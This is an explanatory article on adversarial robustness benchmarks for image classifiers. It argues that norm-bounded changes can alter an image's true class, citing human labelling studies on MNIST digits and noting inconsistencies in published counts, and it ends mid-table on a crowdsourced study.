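# Invalid adversarial examples and the human ceiling on robust image accuracy

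## Norm budgets, true labels and two kinds of adversarial example

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier return the wrong label. In the classic case, someone adds a pattern too faint for people to notice to a photograph, and the network's output changes from the right label to an absurd one. Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to such images in 2013. Researchers have since trained hundreds of classifiers to withstand them and built benchmarks to compare the results.

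A robustness benchmark starts with a labeled test image, such as a photograph of a frog, and sets a norm budget, which is the largest change an attacker may make to the image. An attack is an algorithm that searches the permitted changes for one that makes the classifier output something other than "frog". Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still assigns to their original label under attack, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right without an attack.

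Three image datasets come up often in this work: MNIST (small grey scans of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour thumbnails of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the leaderboard that most researchers now use for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust classifiers on it. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Classifiers with no defence against attack have reached 99.5% clean accuracy on the same pictures.

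The best robust accuracy is about 25 points short of 100%. Roughly 6 of those points come from images that the classifier mislabels before any attack, and the other 18 or so from images that it mislabels only after the attack. For example, an attacked image of a frog may still plainly show a frog, in which case the classifier has failed. But the permitted change may instead have turned the frog into something that people would call a bird, or into nothing recognisable, while the benchmark still counts "frog" as the only right answer. How the 18 points divide between these two cases depends first of all on what a norm budget permits.

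### Norms and budgets

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel if the picture is grey and three per pixel (red, green, blue) if it is in colour. Researchers usually scale them to run from 0 to 1. Write $x$ for the picture and $\delta$ for the list of changes that the attacker adds to it. A norm boils $\delta$ down to a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, listed the three in wide use:

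- The L0 norm counts the entries of $\delta$ that are not zero. It limits how many pixels change, and not by how much.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. Every pixel may move at once, each up to the limit.

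Most of the literature uses the L-infinity norm. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for both training and testing, and later work kept both figures. (Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps, about 3% of the range.) RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and has a separate CIFAR-10 leaderboard for an L2 budget of 0.5. An L2 budget of 3 is also common on ImageNet.

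The MNIST figure is much larger than the others, but MNIST digits are close to pure black and white. A shift of 0.3 takes ink from 1 to 0.7 and paper from 0 to 0.3, which leaves the two easy to tell apart in most places. The figure could not go much higher. As Mądry and colleagues pointed out, an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the digit.

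Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, a change has its greatest L2 length when each of the image's $n$ values moves by the full $\varepsilon$. That length is $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. For the budgets above, the attacker can always reach it, because any value between 0 and 1 can move by at least 0.5 in one direction without leaving that range.

| Pictures | Size | Numbers per picture | L-infinity budget | Longest L2 change inside it |
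|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | about 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | about 6.1 |

The L2 length of a change grows with the size of the picture even when the change per pixel stays the same, which is why *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, described L-infinity as the natural choice for comparing pictures of different resolutions. For the same reason, an L2 budget and an L-infinity budget allow different changes to the same pictures. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, an L2 change of 3 is about 2/255 per value, half of what the L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows. But an attacker could also use the same L2 budget to turn nine of the 150,528 values all the way from black to white, or to shift a hundred of them by 0.3, and the L-infinity budget allows neither.

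None of these numbers measures what a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Adding random noise with the same L2 norm to the original left an image that still showed a goldfinch.

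### Attacks, adversarial training and proofs

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the classifier's loss $L$, a number that is low when the network gives high probability to the original label $y$ and high when it does not. The attacker works out which way to nudge each pixel so that the loss rises, nudges them all by a small step $\alpha$, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the budget:

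$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the norm budget. The loss usually levels off after a few rounds. The formula doesn't account for how the picture looks to a person, so PGD will add part of another animal if that is the quickest way to raise the loss and the budget allows it.

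Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after a single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Each accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find a harmful change that this one missed. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness claims to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident.

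Their remedy was AutoAttack, which RobustBench adopted. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and the fourth makes random square-shaped changes and needs only the network's output scores. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers (not counting those with a random component). In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 it was more than ten points lower.

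Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. At each step of training the program attacks the current batch of images and then adjusts the network to label the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

so that the inner part finds the worst permitted change for each image and the outer part fits the network to it. The label $y$ in this formula is the label of the original picture. The training therefore pushes the network towards answering $y$ everywhere within the budget, whatever $x+\delta$ may have come to show.

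Certification tries to prove that no permitted change to an image will make the network misclassify it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy in the usual way, as the share of images for which this proof succeeds. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, because no attack can succeed on an image for which the proof holds. For one MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein reported a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96%, so the true worst-case accuracy lies within that narrow range. All of these accuracies are measured against the original labels, however, so a proof that a network outputs "3" for every permitted change to an image does not show that the changed images are all still threes.

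### The labelling oracle

Croce and colleagues wrote that they took RobustBench's budgets from the literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label "should stay the same". Checking that assumption requires saying what the true label of an altered image is.

Theorists call the source of that label an oracle. Tramèr and colleagues write it as a function $\mathcal{O}$ that assigns every possible image either to one of the classes or to a "garbage class", $\bot$, for images that nobody could label. In practice, the oracle is a group of people who look at the image and may answer that it shows none of the listed classes. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ that it labels correctly, Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of adversarial example $x^*$.

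A *sensitivity-based* adversarial example satisfies

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

An *invariance-based* adversarial example satisfies

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

In the first case the classifier wrongly changes its answer, and in the second it keeps the same answer even though the true class has changed. The first definition leaves out the oracle and relies on the assumption that the true class has stayed the same. If that assumption fails, the definition also includes an image that really has become a bird and that the classifier now correctly labels "bird".

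Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, with no limit on the size of the change. They produced pictures with quite different contents for which an ImageNet network gave identical probabilities over all thousand classes. Tramèr and colleagues considered only the classifier's final label and later added the limit, because the attack is trivial without one. An attacker could simply replace a picture of an 8 with any other digit that the classifier mislabels as an 8.

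The space of all images can be pictured as a sheet of paper with a vertical line down the middle. People see a 3 in images to the left of the line and a 5 in images to the right. The original image is a dot two centimetres to the left of the line, and the norm budget is a circle around it. If the circle's radius is one centimetre, people see a 3 everywhere inside it, so the classifier is wrong wherever it outputs "5". If the radius is three centimetres, part of the circle crosses the line. A classifier that outputs "3" throughout the circle is then wrong in that part, while one that switches to "5" exactly where people do fails the benchmark on this image.

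If the circle is shrunk to one centimetre, a classifier that is reliable only inside it may well get points far up the page on the left wrong, even though they are still threes. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this trade-off is general, because people don't give all directions equal weight as the norm does.

The definition of invariance-based examples excludes the garbage class, so it does not cover pictures that have become unreadable. The benchmark still scores those pictures against their original labels, and a classifier that must choose one of ten classes has no option for "none of these". An *invalid image* is one that people no longer recognise as its original label, even though the change stayed within the budget. It may look like another class or be unreadable.

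### Visible, persuasive or wrong

Discussions of these images tend to conflate three questions: whether people can see the change, whether it influences their guesses, and whether it makes the label wrong.

Robust accuracy requires only that an attack leave an image's true label unchanged. The change may be visible, although much of the early literature described adversarial changes as imperceptible. For example, an attacked photograph of a frog may have speckle in a clear sky that is obvious beside the original, but the photograph still shows a frog.

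An attack can make a viewer more likely to guess wrong without causing a wrong guess every time. Suppose an experimenter flashes pictures for a fraction of a second each and makes the viewer choose between "cat" and "dog". An attack might change some of those choices even though the same viewer would always name the animal correctly with more time. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) noted in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that some pictures made to fool people in a hurry are so confusing that "I do not know" would be a plausible answer, which a forced choice does not allow.

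An image's original label becomes wrong only if people no longer choose it when they have enough time and may answer "none of these". Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network at an L2 budget of 4.5 and remarked in passing that the changes were large enough to confuse even a person. They judged this from a few samples. Measuring what share of the test set is affected requires a proper labelling experiment.

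### Constant answers and correct answers

Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions of robust error in the literature by what they compare the classifier's answer on the altered image with. One family asks whether the answer stays constant throughout the budget. In its purest form this compares $f(x')$, the answer on an altered image $x'$, with $f(x)$, the answer on the original. Benchmarks compare it with the original true label instead, which comes to the same thing for any image that the classifier had right before the attack. The other family asks whether the answer is correct throughout the budget. Written as the probability of failing on a random test image:

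$$\text{benchmark error} = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon,\; f(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x)\big]$$

$$\text{true error} = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon,\; f(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x')\big]$$

The formulas differ only in the prime on the last $x$. If no permitted change alters the class, $\mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x)$ everywhere within the budget and the two errors are the same. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition truth proximity. If truth proximity fails for even one $x'$ within the budget of some test image, $f(x')$ cannot match both the old class and the new one, so every classifier fails on that image under at least one of the two definitions.

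In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 test images can be altered within the budget so that their true class changes. A classifier that agrees with people on every image has a true error of zero, but its robust accuracy on the benchmark is 95% if the attack finds those alterations. A second classifier that keeps the original label for every alteration within the budget scores 100% but is wrong about all 50 altered images. A score of 100% is therefore possible, but not for a classifier that agrees with people on every image, and in this sense robust accuracy has a human ceiling.

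The gap between the definitions can be very wide. Diochnos and colleagues studied simple yes-or-no rules on strings of bits. In a small instance of their setting, the true answer is "yes" exactly when the first bit is 1, and a learned rule outputs "yes" exactly when the first forty bits are all 1. A random string has about twenty zeros among those forty bits, so an attacker has to flip about twenty bits to change the rule's output, and the rule looks very robust by the constancy test. But if the first bit is 0, flipping it changes the true answer to "yes" while the rule almost always still outputs "no". The exception is a string whose other thirty-nine bits are all 1, which takes a second flip. If the first bit is already 1, the rule is almost certainly wrong before any flip. The rule is therefore at most one bit from an error on nearly every string, and at most two bits from an error on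 the rest.

For this reason Diochnos and colleagues recommended the second definition as the default. Benchmarks still use the first because the second requires the true label of every altered image, and people would have to label a new set of images for each classifier tested. The first definition introduces errors when altered images within the usual budgets change class. Some do on both MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and CIFAR-10, so measuring the error requires counting these images.

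## Handwritten digits changed within a certified budget

An ordinary classifier reduces an image, layer by layer, to one score per class, and it is hard to tell afterwards what information it discarded. In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem with a network $F$ that discards nothing. It turns an image of $d$ numbers into another list of $d$ numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. The first numbers in the list, $z_s$, are the class scores, and the classifier's answer depends only on them, not on the remaining numbers, $z_n$.

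They then combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another, $\tilde z_n$, and ran the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$$

The new picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. On MNIST, a picture of a 3 could have the same ten scores as a picture of an 8. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, slightly lower than the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a widely used network of moderate size. A slower gradient-based search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, a much larger network that cannot be run backwards.

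The ignored numbers, $z_n$, held plenty of information about the class. A second classifier trained on them alone misclassified 0.34% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 0.39% for the original. Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training loss, which does not push a network to use more features once a few are enough to predict the label. To demonstrate this, they added to each training digit a single pixel whose position indicated the class. A standard network made no errors on these training digits but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits, which lacked the pixel. The invertible network misclassified 57.1%, and penalizing class information left in $z_n$ reduced this to 34.7%.

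*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) limited the size of the changes and had a panel of people label the pictures, neither of which the 2018 paper did. It began with a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before passing the picture to a network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely reduces accuracy. It also removes almost any change smaller than 0.5, which makes the classifier very robust by the benchmark's measure. But an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raise a new one from 0 to 0.4. A person then sees two strokes of nearly the same grey, while the rounding restores the original digit before it reaches the network.

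Their other constructed example uses points on two spheres with the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. A classifier that measures length from only 490 of the coordinates gets nearly every random test point right. But an attacker can stretch the ten ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until the point lies on the outer one, and the classifier still outputs "inner". The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates and stretch the other ten to keep it on that sphere, which changes the classifier's answer. The same flaw therefore produces both invariance-based and sensitivity-based examples, depending on where the attacker starts, and a benchmark that tests only for sensitivity would not detect it on the inner sphere.

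### Building the changed digits

Tramèr and colleagues, the same five researchers in a different order, extended the experiment in 2020. Their L0 attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. For a test image of an 8 it runs as follows:

1. Gather all training digits that are not 8s, leaving out the least typical fifth.
2. Rotate each by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example this is a 3.
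3. Mark every pixel where the 8 and the aligned 3 differ by more than half the brightness range.
4. Group the marked pixels into clusters. The example has three.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8 (eight combinations for three clusters) and keep the smallest change that makes a convincing 3.

In the example, changing one of the three clusters was enough to produce a 3, and changing the other two as well only altered more pixels. A person could pick the best candidate by eye, but to save labour the researchers used a generative network to score how plausible each candidate was as a digit of the new class. Leaving out the unneeded clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful images differed from their originals in an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, about 3%.

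Step 2 assumes that a slightly rotated or shifted 3 is still a 3. The researchers checked this with people and dropped the exceptions.

The L-infinity attack is simpler because every pixel has its own allowance. The researchers fixed in advance which digits to aim for (a 1, for instance, always became a 7 or a 4), aligned a training digit $t$ of that class, and moved each pixel of the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. In effect,

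$$x^*_i = x_i + \mathrm{clip}(t_i - x_i,\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon),$$

where "clip" cuts off anything beyond the budget $\varepsilon$. Neither attack consults the classifier under test. One set of images, and one round of human labelling, could therefore serve for every classifier.

One of the researchers also redrew 50 random test digits by hand, trying to turn each into another digit in a pixel editor that enforced the budget. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of training on such images, reports 100 hand-made digits in the published set, which would be consistent with 50 at each of the two L-infinity budgets.

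### Forty people and a 70% rule

Forty evaluators each classified 100 digits, half of them untouched and half drawn at random from the altered ones. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a label other than the original. All evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Altered digits | Share that became another digit |
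|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The published counts for the automated images are inconsistent. Of the 100 L0 images, Tramèr and colleagues counted 55 that had changed, 34 that had not and 18 without agreement, which makes 107. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 changed images, which brings the total to 100, but its table gives 55%. For the L-infinity budget of 0.3, the 2019 text gives 14 changed and 74 unchanged, but the table gives 21% changed. The higher figures probably include every image whose most common answer was a new digit, while the lower ones include only those that passed the 70% rule. Both papers later used the most common answer to sort the images for testing classifiers.

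On the stricter count, 14 of the automated images at 0.3 had become another digit and another 12 had no agreed label.

The automated attack clearly missed many possible changes at 0.4, where the hand-made images succeeded more than twice as often. Robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted change to each image, so the hand-made figures are the better estimate of how many digits can be changed. They are still lower bounds, since a more patient editor might have succeeded with more digits.

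At 0.3, the standard MNIST budget, the 26% is 13 of 50 digits, which would put the human ceiling under a perfect attack at about 74% or lower. With so few digits, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 60% to 84%. But Croce and Hein reported a certified accuracy of 93.32% for an MNIST network, which is above even the top of that range. The best MNIST classifiers therefore already score higher than they could if they followed people's judgement, so changed labels are not what limits their scores.

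### Agreement with robust classifiers

Six classifiers were tested on the images that had changed class and scored against the labels people had given. One was an undefended ResNet-18. Two were adversarially trained, one with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and the other with an L2 budget of 2. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") compares a digit with a learned model of how each class looks, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels. L0-Sparse uses a filter designed to undo changes to a few pixels.

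In each cell below, the first number is robust accuracy by the original labels under an ordinary attack, and the second is agreement with people on the images that had changed class. (The L0 attack for the first number could alter 25 pixels.)

| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 80% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 51% |
| ABS | 43% / 58% | 8% / 14% | 0% / 18% |
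| Binary-ABS | 63% / 47% | 77% / 0% | 60% / 8% |
| L0-Sparse | 45% / 38% | 8% / 19% | 0% / 27% |
| PGD, L-infinity 0.3 | 0% / 56% | 92% / 0% | 7% / 16% |
| PGD, L2 of 2 | 40% / 27% | 1% / 5% | 0% / 19% |

In all three columns, every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. The two with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 agreed with people on none of the images that had changed class at that budget. Agreement is mostly higher at 0.4 than at 0.3. A digit that has changed class after a smaller alteration is closer to its original, so a classifier is more likely to keep the old label.

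The middle column's percentages are consistent with a total of only 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% would be seven images. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues had reported 0% for their undefended network on the L-infinity images and 54% on the L0 images. The 54% was slightly below the figures for two of the defended networks. So how much worse robust classifiers do than ordinary ones depends a good deal on which ordinary network they are compared with.

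Firmer evidence comes from networks that differed only in their training budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture with PGD at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the budget rose, with some harm even at budgets below 0.1. The harm also extended to changes too large for the training to protect against. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on digits that had changed class at 0.3 or 0.4. Training with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all pixel changes and was used as a stand-in for L0, had the same effect on the L0 images.

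### A correct proof and the wrong labels

Tramèr and colleagues then turned to a certified network by Zhang and colleagues. Its makers had proved that for 87% of the MNIST test digits no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 could move the network off the original label. On all 100 automated images at 0.4, whether they had changed class or not, the network output the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on 63% of them, and on the 50 hand-made images it agreed with people on 12%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. (The paper's introduction has 60% in place of 63%.)

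These numbers follow almost directly from the proof. A network that always keeps the original label agrees with people only on images whose digit has not changed. At 0.4, the digit had changed in 37% of the automated images and stayed the same in 63%, which supports the figure in the body of the paper over the one in the introduction. Among the hand-made images, the digit had changed in 88%, leaving 12% where the network and people could agree. Two groups that each cover nearly nine-tenths of the digits must overlap heavily, so if the 50 digits are typical, the proof forces most of these errors.

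The certificate is mathematically sound, but it concerns only the original labels, so a higher certified accuracy at 0.4 would have made the network agree with people less often.

Researchers still use the smaller budget of 0.3. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared several methods that obtain such proofs by passing intervals of possible pixel values through a network. On MNIST at 0.3, they all had nearly the same results. The paper took this as a sign of a performance barrier caused by the limits of this family of methods. But the hand-made digits suggest that getting past the barrier would not bring classifiers closer to how people read digits.

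### Distances that follow the classes

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the use of a distance to stand in for meaning. Write $\mathcal{O}$ for the labelling oracle, as before, and take an image $x$ of class $y$. The smallest change that gives it another class has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

In the sheet-of-paper analogy, $\varepsilon^*$ is the distance from the dot to the line, and no size of circle rules out both kinds of adversarial example. This distance also varies from digit to digit. Jacobsen and colleagues noted in 2019 that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others. A single budget for the whole test set will therefore be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

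A better distance would remove the trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image $x$, every image $x_1$ of the same class and every image $x_2$ of a different class,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2).$$

Any distance that breaks this rule is misaligned. They then proved that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance and one example of each digit, any new picture can be given the label of its nearest example. This label is always correct, because the example of the right class is always nearer than the other nine. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if the distance between two pictures is set to 0 when the classifier gives them the same label and 1 when it does not.

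The lemma rules out a simple formula that would make every robustness test valid for images of any kind, but a test with a small budget could still be valid. Alignment requires every 3, however strangely written, to be nearer to every other 3 than to any 5. A benchmark only requires that the changes it permits preserve the class, and a budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for all or nearly all test images would be small enough for that. Such a benchmark would count only real errors, though it would miss many of them.

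### Features that are too robust

It may seem odd that a network can ignore changes of class and still read 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues offered an explanation in the form of a toy problem with two classes, $z = -1$ and $z = +1$, equally likely. Each data point has $d+2$ features:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2}(1+1/k) \\ -z & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_3, \dots, x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\, k\Big).$$

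The last group of features is normally distributed around a small value that depends on the class. The oracle uses only the sign of $x_1$, which is the true class. In the wide world, $k$ is large. With $k = 100$, the second feature matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

People who compile datasets leave out odd cases, which the model represents by setting $k = 1 + \alpha$ for a small $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $x_2$ matches the class 99% of the time. The classifier $f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x_2)$ therefore has an accuracy of at least $1 - \alpha/2$ on the dataset, apart from a little label noise that the model also includes. Since $x_2$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, no L-infinity change of 0.99 can flip its sign, so the robust accuracy of $f$ at that budget is just as high. But $x_1$ is only $\pm\tfrac12$, so a change slightly above one half reverses the true class without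 changing the output of $f$. An attacker can therefore make $f$ wrong on every point.

Tramèr and colleagues call $x_2$ an overly robust feature because it predicts the label well within the dataset and withstands larger changes than the true class does. They suggest a counterpart in MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it predicts this fairly well, even after L-infinity changes of 0.4.

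They also used the toy problem to argue that the most accurate classifier on the tidy dataset would be vulnerable to tiny changes of order $1/\sqrt d$, spread over the many weak features. This doesn't follow from the formulas as printed. The label depends on the data only through $x_1$, so the most accurate classifier would use $x_1$ and ignore the rest. A trained network may still rely on the weak features, but that needs a separate assumption. This gap doesn't affect the argument about $x_2$.

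A network can fit such a feature only if the training data is consistent with it. If a 3 and a 5 in the training set lay within the budget of each other, no network could be constant around both and classify both correctly. MNIST consists of centred, upright digits in near black and white, so even unlimited examples might never include the in-between shapes that the attack creates.

This suggested putting the missing variety back, so Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotated and shifted each digit before adding an L-infinity change. High robust accuracy at large budgets became harder to reach, as expected if some of the requirements now contradict each other. The networks also agreed with people more often on the 0.4 images, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

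### Whether MNIST is a special case

This kind of experiment is easy on MNIST because a few strokes separate one class from another and the usual budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times the 8/255 of CIFAR-10. The researchers admitted in both papers that MNIST is often a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers had become robust to large changes, and many in the field considered it close to solved. They argued that the trade-off was not yet visible on harder datasets because nobody could train a classifier robust enough to show it.

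Besides the goldfinch, Tramèr and colleagues supported this with an ImageNet photograph in which replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry took a smaller L2 change (23.2) than a nearly invisible alteration (24.3). Small objects are a general problem for L2 budgets because covering one changes few pixels. For L-infinity, they cited a pattern of size 16/255 that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, they cited changes of 25/255 that fooled people and changes of 32/255 that blend one class into another. Two groups had already proposed defences meant to withstand changes of 32/255.

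These examples show that photographs, as well as digits, can change class within a budget that someone has tried to defend, but the changes exceed the budgets that RobustBench uses. Changing the cat took four times the ImageNet budget of 4/255, and the CIFAR-10 changes were three to four times the usual 8/255. The MNIST percentages therefore can't be applied to photographs, where the share of changed labels may be much smaller.

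The same kind of error can occur in data other than images. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, where an attacker adds or removes links. A common budget lets the attacker change 5% of the links, or 263 in one standard citation graph, and concentrate those changes anywhere. The study measured how much of a network's apparent robustness extended beyond the point where the true class had changed. On real graphs, correcting for this did not change the ranking of networks under strong attacks but could change it considerably under weak ones. A benchmark may therefore still rank classifiers correctly even when some of the unchanged answers it counts as robust are wrong.

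### Changes with no upper limit

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, went back to changes of unlimited size, with a lower limit in place of an upper one. The attack looks for an image $x'$ with

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \epsilon_l, \qquad f(x') = y,$$

where $y$ is the original, correct label. It works like PGD in reverse. Each step lowers the loss for the original label, and whenever the image is too close to the original the program pushes it further out. The network stays fully confident while the picture dissolves into coloured noise.

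Five people gave 260 answers in a pilot study on CIFAR-10, with "cannot tell" as an option. They recognised 85% of the clean thumbnails, 63% after an L2 change of 5, 37% after 8 and 8% after 16. At 16 they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The network's labels for all of these images matched the original ones. The percentages are rough because there were only 12 to 23 answers at each level, but a fall from 85% to 8% is far too large to be chance. Random noise of the same L2 size made the pictures about as hard to recognise, and the pilot was too small to detect a difference between the two.

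Most of Borji's other measurements used a second network instead of people. On MNIST, this network correctly classified 94% of the digits even after the largest changes, which had an L2 length of about 11, and Borji concluded that the digits stayed recognisable. But changing every MNIST pixel by 0.4 also gives a length of about 11, and a person with a pixel editor turned 88% of digits into other digits without changing any pixel by more than that. The direction of a change matters as much as its length. A network keeping the original label is also weak evidence that people would keep it, because the networks of Tramèr and colleagues often kept the label when people did not.

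Borji's images also differ in kind from the altered digits, because most of the largest changes lead to the garbage class, which the definition of invariance-based examples excludes. The size of the changes has no upper limit, so the images can't count as invalid in a benchmark. The attack succeeded every time, both on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one with a robust accuracy of 45%. This doesn't conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes networks worse on altered digits, because the attack's success rate on the ordinary network was already 100% and couldn't rise.

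The smaller changes in the pilot, with L2 sizes of 1 and 2.5, are closer to what a benchmark permits. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. People recognised 88% of the pictures at both sizes, no fewer than when the pictures were clean. This is mild evidence that changes of about this size rarely make a thumbnail unrecognisable by accident, but Borji's attack was not designed to alter what people see.

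## How people respond to attacks made on ordinary networks

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tried to mislead people with image changes about as large as those in earlier work. They recruited 399 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and gave each 25 pictures to label. Participants chose from ten answers for each picture, with no "none of these" option. They took about six minutes on average, or about 14 seconds per picture.

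Each participant saw only one of three kinds of picture: untouched, altered but meant to resemble the original, or altered and meant to look different, so nobody could use the original as a hint. The altered pictures also had to fool a network, and Sharif and colleagues used the adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers of Mądry and colleagues for this. Their study therefore tests how much a change of a given size can do to a picture, and provides little evidence about attacks on ordinary networks.

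### Two changes of the same size

A member of the team altered 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's answers, trying to change as few pixels as possible and still mislead both the network and a person. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784.

A program made the misleading CIFAR-10 thumbnails using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which rates how alike two pictures look, with 1 as the highest rating. For the L-infinity images, the program ran PGD with a budget of 0.1 and adjusted the picture after each step to lower its SSIM with the original. To make the similar-looking versions, it raised the SSIM instead. For the L2 images, it started from a picture at a distance of exactly 6 from the original that had a very low (or very high) SSIM with it. It then took gradient steps, rescaling the change to a length of 6 after each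 one.

| Pictures and size of change | People | Untouched | Altered to look similar | Altered to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
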